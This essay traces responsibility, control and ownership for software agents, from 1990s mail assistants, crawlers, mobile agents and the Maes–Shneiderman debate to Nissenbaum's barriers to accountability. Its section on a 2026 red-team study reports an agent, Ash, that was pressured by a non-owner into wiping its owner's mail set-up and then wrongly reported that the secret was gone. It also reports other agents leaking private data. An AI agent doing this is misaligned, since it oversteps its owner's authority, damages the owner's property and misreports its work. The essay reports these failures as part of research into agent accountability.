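# Responsibility, control and ownership for software agents that act for people, copy themselves or evolve

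## Software agents and self-copying programs in the 1990s

A software agent is a program that carries out a task for a person or organisation and decides some of the steps itself. Researchers had written about such programs for decades, but agents became a popular subject in the 1990s, when the growth of the Internet created tasks for them, such as sorting a person's mail, collecting pages from the World Wide Web or buying a ticket on another company's computer. Some researchers also imagined agents that would reproduce and evolve across a network.

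Such programs raised the questions of who is responsible for what they do, whether anyone can control them after their release, and what makes a program belong to one person rather than another, or to nobody. These questions were partly speculative in 1995, because most agents did very little. They are practical again in 2026, when people leave AI agents, often in large groups, to work on long tasks without supervision. *Back to the Future*, by the commentator spellboundproductions, presents a commercial agent system from 1994 as a forerunner of these newer agents.

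The word "agent" has two histories in computing. *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (Reagle, 1998) traced one to artificial intelligence research in 1959, where the word meant a small part of a larger self-organising system. In the other, network engineers used it for a service that acts on behalf of another. By 1994 agent research had its own meetings and a special issue of a leading computing magazine, and Reagle described the 1990s as the decade of the agents, with a good deal of hype. Both senses matter here, because a program that acts but serves nobody has no obvious person behind it, and a program that serves someone but acts only on command is an ordinary tool.

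### Direct manipulation and delegation

Most software of the period worked by direct manipulation: the user clicked, typed or touched the screen, and the program carried out that one command, then waited for the next. Pattie Maes, who led an agents research group at the MIT Media Lab, thought this could not last. In *Intelligent Software* (1995), she pointed out that millions of untrained people were acquiring computers that still required training. Passive programs were also little help with jobs of indefinite length, such as searching for information.

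Maes proposed delegation, in which a user gives an agent a goal and the authority to pursue it instead of commanding each step. The agent can then work while the user does something else. Other researchers disputed whether this was wise, and Maes acknowledged a drawback. In remarks published by Edge, she compared a software agent to a travel agent, who knows some of a client's preferences but may not do things exactly as the client would. She added that the client might do the job better with enough time.

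Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected about ten definitions of an agent in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* and found no agreement on what separates agents from ordinary software. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. Whether a program is an agent does not depend on its task. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand is typically not an agent, while one that monitors the typing and corrects errors as they appear might be.

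Franklin and Graesser admitted that a thermostat meets their definition of an agent. They deliberately left out the idea of acting for someone else with permission, and without that idea it is hard to begin asking who is responsible for a program.

### The main kinds

The first kind is the assistant that learns from its user. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes one built for electronic mail. Each time the user dealt with a message, the program stored the message's features (the sender, the recipients, words in the subject line, whether the user had replied) and what the user did. For a new message, it looked for the most similar stored cases, giving more weight to features that had correlated with the user's past actions. It then predicted an action and calculated its confidence, which was high when the most similar cases all had the same action and any cases with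 a different action were less similar.

The user set two thresholds that determined what the agent did next. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could inspect. Each type of action had its own thresholds, so a cautious user could let the agent file messages freely but require near certainty before it deleted one. The "do-it" threshold marks where delegation starts, because below it a person still approves every step. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995) described a later product of the same group, a mail agent named Maxims that showed its recommendations in an extra column beside the messages.

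A web robot, spider or crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically by following links. Matthew Gray of MIT wrote an early one, the World Wide Web Wanderer, in the spring of 1993. In *Measuring the Growth of the Web*, Gray calls it the first automated Web agent. He first wanted to discover new sites but soon began counting them, finding 130 in June 1993 and 23,500 two years later.

The nicknames are slightly misleading. Koster explained in *The Web Robots FAQ* that a robot stays on its operator's computer and requests documents from other sites, rather than travelling between them as a virus does. The owner of a web server therefore runs none of the robot's code and only has to handle its requests, though these could still be a considerable burden. David Eichmann, who operated a spider himself, reported in 1994 that many known spiders did not limit how fast they fetched documents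 or how often they repeated a request. In *Ethical Web Agents*, he warned that a poorly designed spider could severely slow the servers it visited.

A mobile agent moves between computers while running, taking its code and current state with it, and resumes on arrival. The best-known system was Telescript, from the Californian company General Magic. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, gave the example of an agent that goes to a ticket seller's computer to get seats for *Phantom of the Opera*, then to a florist's to order roses for the same day. The user's computer needs to be connected only when sending the agent out and receiving it back.

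White argued for this design partly by counting messages. A user who deletes every file older than two months from a distant server by remote commands needs one exchange to list the files and one more for each deletion, or 2(*n* + 1) messages for *n* files. Fifty files take 102 messages. An agent that carries the deletion rule to the server takes one message, however many files there are. This was a serious advantage on the slow and expensive connections of the time, though Koster noted that such agents could travel only between special servers and were not yet widespread on the Internet. Much of the writing about them described a marketplace that did not yet exist.

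Self-copying programs were already common, mostly as a nuisance. A program replicates when it makes further running copies of itself, and the two familiar examples are the virus and the worm. *Agent Safety and Security*, by Goldschlag, Landwehr and Reed of the US Naval Research Laboratory, defined a virus as hidden malicious code that attaches itself to another program and spreads when that program runs. A worm is an independent program that spreads by itself within or between systems, and it need not be malicious. In *Things that Go Bump in the Net*, David Chess of IBM Research saw no hard line between the two. His example of a worm was the one that disrupted the Internet in 1988.

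The last kind, the evolving agent, develops through repeated copying, variation and selection, so no one writes its final behaviour. Maes and her colleagues built a small system of such agents to find articles in a database. Users rated the agents, and the system bred a new generation from the most successful. Maes reported that each generation matched its owner's interests better than the last. She extrapolated from this to an electronic ecosystem, with parasites and symbiosis, in the networks of the next century, but acknowledged that the experiments so far were limited.

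### Why a mobile agent looked like a virus

In a May 1994 article on General Magic in *The Economist*, the journalist David Bennahum wrote that an agent "looks disconcertingly like a computer virus" because it does things on other people's computers that those people may not want. The passage is preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. Two years later, Goldschlag and colleagues wrote that, by their definitions, an agent was "indistinguishable from a worm". Franklin and Graesser listed computer viruses as one class of software agent, alongside task-specific agents and entertainment agents.

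Mobile agents and worms work in similar ways. Both arrive from elsewhere, run on a host (a computer that runs someone else's agent, together with the computer's operator) and use its processing time without further instructions from whoever sent them. The host cannot rely on inspection to separate good programs from bad. Goldschlag and colleagues observed that when a user imports programs to run on his own machine, it is in general impossible to detect the moment when one starts to misbehave.

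A mobile agent can still be distinguished from a worm, because an agent that moves leaves one running copy, while a worm that replicates leaves two, then four, and so on. Chess, at IBM Research, recognised that this difference could disappear. If one agent can create another, runaway reproduction becomes possible, and the system must charge for offspring or limit their number. Telescript allowed some agents to create others, within limits. Whether a mobile agent could become a worm therefore depended on the rules of the system it ran in.

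The designers also said that Telescript agents, unlike viruses, were not anonymous. White argued that an agent could not conceal or falsify the person or organisation it represented, and that this would help to keep viruses out. General Magic also promised that an agent would be inert data on any computer not running Telescript. Bennahum was not sure that hackers would let the plan go smoothly.

People were already running strangers' code before software agents. Goldschlag and colleagues pointed out that printing a PostScript document means sending a program to the printer, and that a faulty or malicious program can spoof or spoil later print jobs. People had learned to live with that risk, and agents would ask them to accept the same kind of risk from programs that could move between computers, spend money and carry private data.

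### How the three questions arose

Near the end of her 1995 article, Maes listed some unsolved problems, including whether users should "be held responsible for the actions of their agents". In an interview with *Wired* that year, now in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, she said an agent might take up too much time on a machine or buy something its user did not want.

If a user asks an agent for a ticket to Friday's play and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for Saturday, the word "responsible" can mean at least three things.

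- **Moral responsibility** is being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome. The user may deserve no blame if her instruction was clear. The designer, meaning whoever wrote or trained the agent, may deserve some if he knew that it confused dates and released it anyway.
- **Accountability** is being obliged to explain an outcome to others and to face consequences for it. The company that supplied the agent may owe the user an explanation, and may lose her custom, whichever employee made the mistake.
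- **Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it may exist without fault. A court might order the company to refund the ticket even if its staff had tested the program with care.

Responsibility, control and ownership can fall on different people, or on no one. Maes did not separate the three, but her article shows why delegation complicates them all. She described the older way of using a computer as "exercising complete control (and taking responsibility for every move the computer makes)", which ties responsibility to control. Delegation gives up part of the control, and she did not say what then happens to the responsibility. Eichmann had already noticed that an agent's own operator could face substantial charges for something the program did.

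Maes also asked whether a growing population of agents would leave enough computing power and communications capacity for the things people want to do. The overloaded web servers of 1994 were a modest early sign of this problem. Chess described a worse version, in which a vast number of similarly programmed agents overload one server, all switch to the same fallback server, and overload that one too. The servers can fail even when every agent works as its designer intended, and it would be odd to blame any single user for the failure.

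Agents were useful because they worked unattended, but this also raised the question of control. Franklin and Graesser remarked that a human can often pull the plug on a program, "but not always", and that a user might be unable to call back a mobile agent on the Internet. She might not even know that she needed to, since, as White noted, agents typically ran on servers, where she was less likely to see them going wrong than on her own machine.

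An agent's owner seemed easy to identify only while the agent stayed on its user's computer. Maes used "user" and "owner" almost interchangeably, which is reasonable for a mail assistant on one person's computer. According to MIT News, she also distinguished agents that resemble pets, which are connected to a person, from "free agents". Hosts need a way to tell the two apart, since Goldschlag and colleagues expected a host to identify the person behind an agent before deciding what the agent could use. A copy of a copy, or a program bred over many generations, may have several possible owners: the person who started the first one, the designer of the system that produced it, and the users whose ratings kept its ancestors running.

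## What a person hands over by delegating to a program

By 1997 Maes's group at MIT had built Kasbah, an electronic marketplace where software agents bought and sold second-hand goods for people. A user selling a U2 album could tell her agent to ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9, and hold out on price until near the end of a two-month limit. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from a public debate between Maes and Ben Shneiderman in which Maes described Kasbah.

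The seller has clearly handed over the haggling. It is harder to say whether she has handed over anything else, because delegation can involve four separate things: the work, the choice of means, the user's access rights, and responsibility for the result.

### Work, means, access and responsibility

A person who delegates a task to an agent always hands over the work, but can hand over more or less of the choice of how to do it. A seller using Kasbah set a price range and a deadline and left the agent to bargain within those limits, while someone who asks an agent to arrange "a nice holiday" leaves it nearly all the decisions.

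How well a user can supervise those choices depends partly on why she delegates. In *A Note About the Semantics of Delegation*, the computer-security researchers Crispo and Christianson distinguished people who are too busy to do a task from people who lack the skill. A busy manager usually has authority over the assistant who does the job and may be able to undo the result. Someone who lacks the skill picks an agent by its reputation or on a friend's recommendation, often does not know its strategy, and may be unable to reverse what it does. Crispo and Christianson expected people to use agents for lack of skill at least as often as for lack of time.

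A person who delegates a task can hand over access, decisions or both. Stalder (2000), in *Intelligent Agents*, compared a personal agent to a neighbour who has a key and waters the plants, and to a secretary who decides which phone calls to pass on. The neighbour can enter the whole house but decides almost nothing, while the secretary makes decisions with little access beyond the telephone. A software agent often needs both, since an agent that chooses and buys a ticket must be able to spend the user's money.

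Stalder argued that a user authorises a program to act and remains willing to answer for what it does. He therefore objected to the common statement that she delegates responsibility to it. His account reasonably describes what a user ought to accept, but a user billed for something she never wanted may not accept that responsibility.

### "I delegated it, so it was not my act"

Her defence would run like this:

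1. The agent chose the act and carried it out.
2. A person answers only for acts that she chose or carried out herself.
3. Therefore the user does not answer for this act.

If the program is a tool, the first premise is false. Maes gave the example of a mail rule that forwards every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. Suppose the rule forwards a private letter. The user may not have expected this, but she chose the rule, and the program decided nothing.

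An employee does make choices, so in that comparison the first premise holds but the second fails. When a manager sends an assistant to buy a ticket, the assistant buys it, but delegating the purchase is the manager's own act. She chose the assistant, gave the instructions and decided how closely to check the result, and other people may fairly ask her about all of that.

Comparing a program to an employee also overrates many programs, because they lack an employee's discretion. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, in *The Social Life of Information* (2000), observed that human delegation relies on "sympathetic disobedience" as much as on obedience. A good stockbroker will hold back an order when there is too little trading to execute it sensibly, while the online trading systems of the time executed such orders as given. Trade unions have long known that employees can make work impossible by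 following their contracts to the letter. A user whose agent lacks this discretion has to foresee more in her instructions, and she bears more responsibility if they are poor.

The user's defence is strongest if the agent resembles a professional. Johnson and Powers's *Computers as Surrogate Agents* proposed that model, using "surrogate agency" to mean acting within a role to pursue someone else's interests, as lawyers and stockbrokers do. A client can sue a broker who falls below a certain standard of diligence or authority. If she chose a reputable broker and told him accurately what she wanted, he is largely responsible for his blunder, and the second premise is close to true.

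But this works because the broker can take on the responsibility. He has duties to the client and can compensate her. A program that buys the wrong shares has no money to compensate the user and no licence that can be revoked, so any responsibility the user gives up has to pass to another person, such as the designer. Johnson and Powers suggested that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before putting them into operation. They left open whether the agents, their designers or both would then be accountable.

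Dowling (2003), in *Intelligent agents in an e-literate society*, was wary of the word "agent" because it encourages users to trust software as they would a human agent. People trust human agents partly because they expect them to follow a professional code, and the software has no such code behind it. Some human agents, such as estate agents, also serve more than one party. Similarly, a user may imagine an obedient servant when the program partly serves the company that supplied it.

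The defence therefore fails as a general rule, but a weaker version holds. A user's share of responsibility shrinks when an agent does something she neither authorised nor had reason to expect, provided she took care in choosing and instructing it. Shneiderman gave an example of shared responsibility. During one of the debates, Alan Wexelblat took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. It focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually a poster behind the speakers, so almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman accepted part of the responsibility because he had not given Wexelblat adequate instructions. He thought Wexelblat might also be partly responsible as the direct user, and the manufacturer for a design that gave no useful feedback.

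### Shneiderman and Maes on staying in command

Shneiderman opened the debate by predicting that responsibility would be its central issue. He argued that people take responsibility for their actions on a computer when they understand the display, can predict what a command will do and feel in control. He concluded that designers should focus on giving users better controls.

One of Shneiderman's examples was a display of 4,700 young offenders' records from the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice. It plotted each offender's age against the number of days officials took to decide on treatment, and users could click on any point for details. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases had taken far longer. Some unexpected lines looked like a bug but turned out to be groups of people whom the police had brought in on the same day in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program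 an agent to anticipate all such patterns, which a person could pick out in a tenth of a second.

He also complained that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" weakened human responsibility. The popular press already blamed computers for failures that, in his view, a programmer or an operator had caused.

Maes replied that people would have to delegate however good the controls became. The Web was too disorderly and changed too quickly for anyone to lay it all out on a screen, its new users had little training, and everyone had more to keep track of. There were also jobs people did not want to do themselves. She said she would not repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. She did not know exactly how her mechanic worked, and did not mind giving up control over the details if the mechanic did the job acceptably and saved her time.

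Maes set two conditions, which she called understanding and control. Users must be able to understand what the agent does and where its limits lie, and they must be able to take over when they want to. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she worked on applications where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Shneiderman added that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped them.

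By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than its title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on programs that adapt to their users. He accepted that such methods could work out of sight, like the automatic adjustments in a car engine, if the driver could still predict what the car would do. Maes thought that much of their disagreement came from studying different people. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers might spend a couple of hours a week on the Web.

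Maes left the question of responsibility open in 1995, but later said that people should take responsibility for their agents because the software runs on their behalf and they have delegated tasks to it. She did not see why the problem was specific to agents "as opposed to software in general".

That last remark is hard to reconcile with Maes's own description of agents. Ordinary software waits for a command, so its user is normally present when something happens. Maes describes an agent as taking the initiative, changing with experience and running while its user does something else, so the user may learn of a mistake only afterwards. Shneiderman's point about control therefore still matters. If it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they understand and can direct, then it is fair to blame the user only when Maes's two conditions are met, and a designer who fails to meet them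 weakens the case for blaming the user.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat the old dispute as a matter of degree. They define five levels of autonomy, from least to most autonomous, by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a designer can make a very capable agent ask before it acts. Maes's 1993 mail assistant worked somewhat like this. Its user approved actions below the "do-it" threshold and only observed those above it.

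### Lanier's objection

The computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation* (1995), rejected the whole idea as "both wrong and evil". He had practical complaints, among them that advertisers would learn to bribe or hack people's agents, but his main charge was that agents lead people to diminish themselves. It goes in five steps:

1. A person defers to a program because she believes it to be smart and autonomous.
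2. She begins to think of the program as being like a person.
3. She then begins to think of herself as being like the program.
4. She limits herself to the categories that the computer can represent, without noticing what she has lost.
5. If the program is an agent, it also contains a model of her, and she unconsciously keeps to behaviour that fits the model.

An agent's model of its user is bound to be crude. Lanier imagined an agent inferring from a person's interest in Balinese ritual that he must like travel, and therefore offering him a travel game show. As the person adapts to the agent, its guesses come true more often, so its apparent success may reflect a change in him rather than an improvement in the program. If Lanier was right, a user can hand over her own idea of what she wants, even though none of her instructions mention it.

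Lanier gave little evidence. He invited readers to watch people contort themselves to use Apple's Newton, a handheld computer with some agent features, but he offered no experiment. Each step in his argument is plausible, but none follows necessarily from the one before. For example, a person can follow a program's film recommendations for years without coming to think of herself as a program.

Lanier anticipated the reply that users could be allowed to see and edit the agent's model of them. He wrote that this would satisfy him but would also abolish the agent, because he held that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the user's psychology. His argument therefore depends largely on how he defines an agent. The user of Maes's mail assistant could inspect a record of what it had done, and it still acted without her. Lanier's objection is a good one against delegating to a program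 that one never examines, but it doesn't apply to all agents.

Maes accepted part of the criticism. In her interview with Edge, she adapted Marshall McLuhan's idea that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation, giving the example of people who rely on pocket calculators and lose the ability to calculate in their heads. She did not mind losing the habit of checking the fridge for milk, but was more concerned about news, because an agent that keeps supplying more of what a person already reads could leave him with one kind of story. Her group therefore built two versions of a newspaper agent, one that selected articles for the reader and one that highlighted articles that might interest him but left the whole newspaper in place, so he could still come across something unexpected.

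Highlighting works well when the user has time to look at everything, but it leaves her with some of the work she wanted to delegate. It also helps less with more serious purchases. Lanier, in *My Problem with Agents*, asked what would happen when agents shopped for medicine or a child's education. He expected "counter-agent agencies" to find out how the agents worked and attract them, using knowledge that ordinary people would not have.

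### Control over one's own ends

In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) took up a similar worry but did not conclude that people should give up agents. They proposed adding user autonomy to the qualities by which researchers already judged agents, such as competence, efficiency and reliability. In *User Autonomy*, a report on a workshop the two organised, Friedman (1998) defined user autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions and to be guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals.

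The definition makes the user's ends central, while Shneiderman had mostly discussed the user's control over the means. A traveller who lets an agent pick the airline gives up a choice of means and may be freer as a result. But if the agent steers her towards a city she didn't want to visit, she loses some control over her ends.

Friedman listed four ways in which a system can undermine a user's autonomy:

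- It may lack a capability that she needs. A workstation for video calls had no simple switch for the microphone, so its users could not easily get a moment of privacy.
- It may have the capability but be too complex for her to use, for example because it requires long sequences of key presses.
- It may hide how it works. A mail filter might delete messages without revealing on what basis it chose them.
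- Its supplier may misrepresent it, so that she forms false expectations of what it can do for her.

Hidden workings are the most troublesome of these for agents that learn. Some designers had tried to help by making the agent show another situation in which it recommended a similar action. Friedman credited them for this but noted that the rule behind the recommendation stayed hidden. A user may therefore like every result she sees and still not know whether the agent is following her principles or its results have only happened to match them so far.

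The list also helps in judging blame. A user whom the supplier misled has a better excuse than one who never opened a clear settings page. Friedman did not claim that more user autonomy is always better, since a system may need to restrain malicious users and well-meaning ones with poor judgment. One workshop participant had worked on software for training people to start a steam propulsion plant and found that several startup sequences worked. The US Navy wanted its trainees to learn only one, and Friedman thought it had good reasons, since crews rotate and people under stress may do better with a fixed procedure.

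### Buying and choosing as social acts

An agent can respect a user's goals only if the user has some, and Brown and Duguid doubted that people's goals are very settled. They cited the anthropologist Jean Lave's study of supermarket shoppers. The shoppers set out with lists that looked like instructions for a program, and afterwards explained their purchases in terms of best buys and lowest prices. But while shopping, they kept changing their goals, their preferences and even their rules. They found out what they wanted partly by shopping, so someone who delegates the task may not find this out.

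Negotiation has a similar difficulty. People who bargain also want to be able to deal with each other again, and will drop a justified demand for that reason. An agent with only a price target has no such reason to give way. Brown and Duguid described experiments at IBM and MIT in which trading programs got into severe price wars and drove human suppliers out of the market.

They also asked whose interests a shopping agent served. Amazon had accepted payment from publishers for some of its book endorsements, and American Airlines had weighted a reservation system in favour of its own flights. A customer could hardly tell whether a bad recommendation was due to bias or incompetence.

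The objection is strongest for purchases in which taste and relationships matter. It is weaker for Kasbah's CD seller, who knows what she wants and may never deal with the buyer again. But Brown and Duguid's argument about responsibility applies to simple purchases too. They argued that an owner who must answer for an agent needs some insight into its decisions and some control over them, and that most users cannot see how their agents work. The agents would then have "autonomy without accountability", and their owners might have "accountability without control". Maes said that people should take responsibility for their agents, but doing so does not give them that insight or control.

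### Telling the agent's acts from the user's

Dividing responsibility between a user and an agent requires knowing which of them did what. If a user gives an agent her password, every computer it logs in to records its actions as hers. Neither she nor the agent's supplier can then prove whether she or the agent made a purchase.

Crispo and Christianson showed that more careful systems had a version of the same fault. These systems used pairs of cryptographic keys, with a private key for signing messages and a matching public key for checking the signatures. To delegate, the user created a new pair and signed a statement, or token, that named the public key and listed the rights she was granting. She then gave the private key to the agent, which used it to sign its requests. But she could keep a copy of the private key and sign requests that looked exactly like the agent's.

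One example is a company that pays a flight-finding service to book the cheapest fares. The service promises a refund if the company finds the same flight for less. A dishonest company could use its copy of the agent's key to book an expensive fare in the agent's name, then point to the cheaper one and claim the refund. The records would show that the agent made the booking.

Crispo and Christianson called the existing arrangement delegation of rights and proposed replacing it with delegation of responsibility. Under their protocol, the agent chooses its own pair of keys and reveals only the public one. The user signs a token that specifies the agent, the task, the public key and the period the permission covers. The agent attaches the token to each request and signs the request with its private key. The token proves that the user authorised the agent, and the signature proves that the agent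 made the request, so neither the user nor the agent can pass off its own act as the other's.

Crispo and Christianson defined a party as responsible for an action if an unbiased observer who read the records would conclude that the party most probably performed it. They said they meant this definition for auditing, not for law. Their scheme requires the agent's key to be out of the user's reach. That is realistic when another company runs the agent, but someone who runs an agent on her own computer can usually copy anything stored there, including the key.

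### An agent that obeyed the wrong person

Rogers reported in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* (2025) that Maes, thirty years after her *Wired* interview, was as optimistic as ever about personal automation. But she also thought that "extremely naive" engineers were neglecting how people interact with these systems. Agents were still easy to trick, and users trusted them when they should not.

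A year later, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) described a test in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to trick six agents and make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, on which it could run commands freely. It could also use e-mail and the chat service Discord, and rewrite its own instructions. Each had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Such a test can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

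One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and it agreed. When Ash then revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the e-mail containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail, but Natalie kept pressing, and it eventually said it could reset the whole mail account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped its mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone.

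In Shapira and colleagues' detailed account, Ash destroyed only the mail set-up on its own machine, which Chris had to reinstall by hand. The e-mail was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, although they later refer to the incident as deleting the owner's entire mail server. Ash had damaged its owner's property at the request of someone else, who did not get what she had asked for.

The first premise of the delegation defence clearly holds here, since Chris neither ordered the reset nor knew about it. He had never delegated that work, but he had given the agent access with almost no limit on how it could be used, and Natalie could use that access just by asking. The experiment allowed this freedom on purpose. A company that gave an agent the same freedom over its customers' mail could not disclaim all responsibility for the result.

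Natalie's part is easier to judge. Someone who talks a neighbour's gardener into cutting down a tree answers for the tree, although the gardener does not work for her. The gardener would answer for it too, but Ash, unlike the gardener, can neither pay nor lose its livelihood. Shapira and colleagues name two candidates for blame besides Natalie, Ash and Chris: the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to its machine, and the company that trained the language model.

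Better records would not settle who was at fault. Under Crispo and Christianson's scheme, a signature could have shown that Ash, not Chris, reset the account, but nobody doubted that. The researchers had the full conversation and knew what everyone had done, and they still left the question of fault open.

A human secretary would normally know whose instructions count, but Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents had no reliable way to represent whom they served, whom else their actions affected and what they owed to each. By default, the agents satisfied whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 e-mails. A different agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then disclosed the whole message that contained it. But the agents sometimes used discretion, which Brown and Duguid had thought impossible for software. When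 Natalie asked one to forge the sender's address on an e-mail, it refused, even after she called the request a harmless exercise.

OpenClaw is also evidence against Lanier's claim that an editable agent is not an agent. An owner can read and change the text files that hold the agent's personality and instructions. The agent can still act without her, although the agents in this study mostly waited for people to direct them. Chris could not learn from those files how the language model would respond to Natalie's pressure, so OpenClaw still has the hidden rules that troubled Friedman.

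A common remedy is to require a person's approval for drastic steps. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) favours systems that keep some human control, rather than ones that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, and Feng and colleagues include approver among the roles they describe. Ash asked for approval twice before the reset, but it asked Natalie rather than its owner. Requiring approval protects an owner only if the agent can tell who the owner is, and OpenClaw identifies the owner in text that the model cannot verify.

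## Moral responsibility when many people shape an agent

Shapira and colleagues knew exactly what everyone had said to Ash, but still left open who was at fault. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described this kind of difficulty in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She feared that as computers took over work from people, nobody would answer for a growing amount of harm, and society would attribute it to the victims' bad luck.

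The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the conditions for blame that Nissenbaum took from another philosopher, Joel Feinberg. To be at fault for a harm, a person must have caused it, either intentionally or through carelessness, and the harm must be of the kind that this fault made likely. Software tends to separate cause from fault. A programmer who makes a careless mistake may be far away when it does damage, while the user who runs the program may have done nothing careless.

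### Nissenbaum's four barriers

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, revisits four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum had identified earlier. One is the problem of "many hands". In a software company, no single person makes all the decisions. Separate teams write some parts of a program and borrow others from elsewhere, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that can also fail.

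With an agent, even more people can contribute to a mistake. If a ticket agent buys a seat for the wrong day, it may have misread the date, received the wrong date from the seller's program, or followed an ambiguous instruction from its user. A mobile agent also depends on the host that runs it. Many agents now rely on a model that one company trained for general use and another adapted. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the first company may share the blame if it did not make clear what the model was suitable for.

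Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. Nissenbaum objected that people then accept the damage as the consequence of "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". An error that was once inevitable becomes careless when programmers have a tool that would have caught it. But machine learning has made the excuse more plausible, because even a well-made system makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an accuracy of 94%, whose developers can respond to any wrong diagnosis by saying they expected some errors. The supplier of a shopping agent that gets six purchases in a hundred wrong could say the same.

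They answer that an error rate results from human decisions. Somebody decided that 94% was good enough. With Maes's mail assistant, the user partly made that decision by setting the "do-it" threshold.

People also blame the computer itself. Once they have found one explanation for an accident, Nissenbaum wrote, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". She compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. An agent is more tempting to blame than a bullet because it often replaces someone who was responsible for the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the illusion that responsibility has passed to the computer is especially strong when a system both makes a decision and carries it out without human oversight, and people often delegate to agents in this way.

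Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies were strengthening their property rights in their programs while using licence terms to deny responsibility for the results. An agent's supplier can likewise keep the code secret while telling the user that both the agent and its mistakes are hers. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar move as treating "the human user as scapegoat". Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders cannot examine the program to see whether the supplier was at fault.

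### Nissenbaum's remedies

Nissenbaum proposed that people should presume someone is accountable for a failure unless careful inquiry shows that it was nobody's fault. This is a sensible rule for agents, since the supplier usually has the best records and the strongest reason to claim that the cause can't be determined. Even under this rule, an inquiry may not find anyone at fault.

Nissenbaum also wanted to keep accountability separate from compensation. A company that refunds the price of a wrong ticket has compensated the user, but it may never have found out why the agent bought it. Guidelines for producing safer software would make it easier to tell whether a bug resulted from negligence. She recommended strict liability, which makes a supplier pay without proof of fault, for defective consumer software and for software that greatly affects society.

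The philosopher John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argued that one person's being responsible does not mean that others are not. In cases of many hands, then, each person's blame does not shrink just because more people are involved. If a designer releases an agent that confuses dates and a user ignores a clear warning about it, both have done something wrong, and neither is completely excused by what the other did.

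Cooper and colleagues doubt that finding the guilty person case by case will be enough. They use the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea of accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another, which can question and judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. Institutions should therefore decide in advance who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. For an agent that buys tickets, this might mean that the supplier must explain any purchase a user disputes, whether or not anyone at the company was careless.

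They cite computer scientists' response to discrimination by algorithms as evidence that the barriers can be weakened. Many researchers traced unfair results to biased data and developed training methods to correct for it, when they could have dismissed the results as bugs or as an unavoidable property of machine learning.

### Whom computer science students blamed

Nissenbaum's worry about scapegoats depends on people sincerely blaming computers, rather than saying "the computer did it" as a figure of speech. Friedman and Millett (1995) tested this in *It's the Computer's Fault* by interviewing 29 male computer science undergraduates at a leading research university in California. They tried to recruit as many women as men, but too few women were enrolled in the subject.

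Each interview lasted an hour and a half. Most of the students (79%) said that computers could make decisions, 45% said they could have intentions, and 83% said at least one of the two. Every student who thought computers could make decisions also thought those decisions differed from human ones. The students largely agreed that a computer follows fixed rules, but disagreed over whether following rules counts as deciding.

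Friedman and Millett then described two accidents. In one, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, another error caused a system for rating job seekers to reject a qualified worker. In different versions of each accident, nobody intervened, a person with little authority or expertise ran the system (a hospital orderly, in the radiation case), or an expert with authority oversaw it (the attending physician). On average, 21% of the students consistently blamed the computer, and the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. At most six students blamed the computer in any version, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of oversight.

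When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in causing the harm. When they blamed people, 80% referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. In Feinberg's terms, the students who blamed the computer had shown that it was a cause but not that it was at fault.

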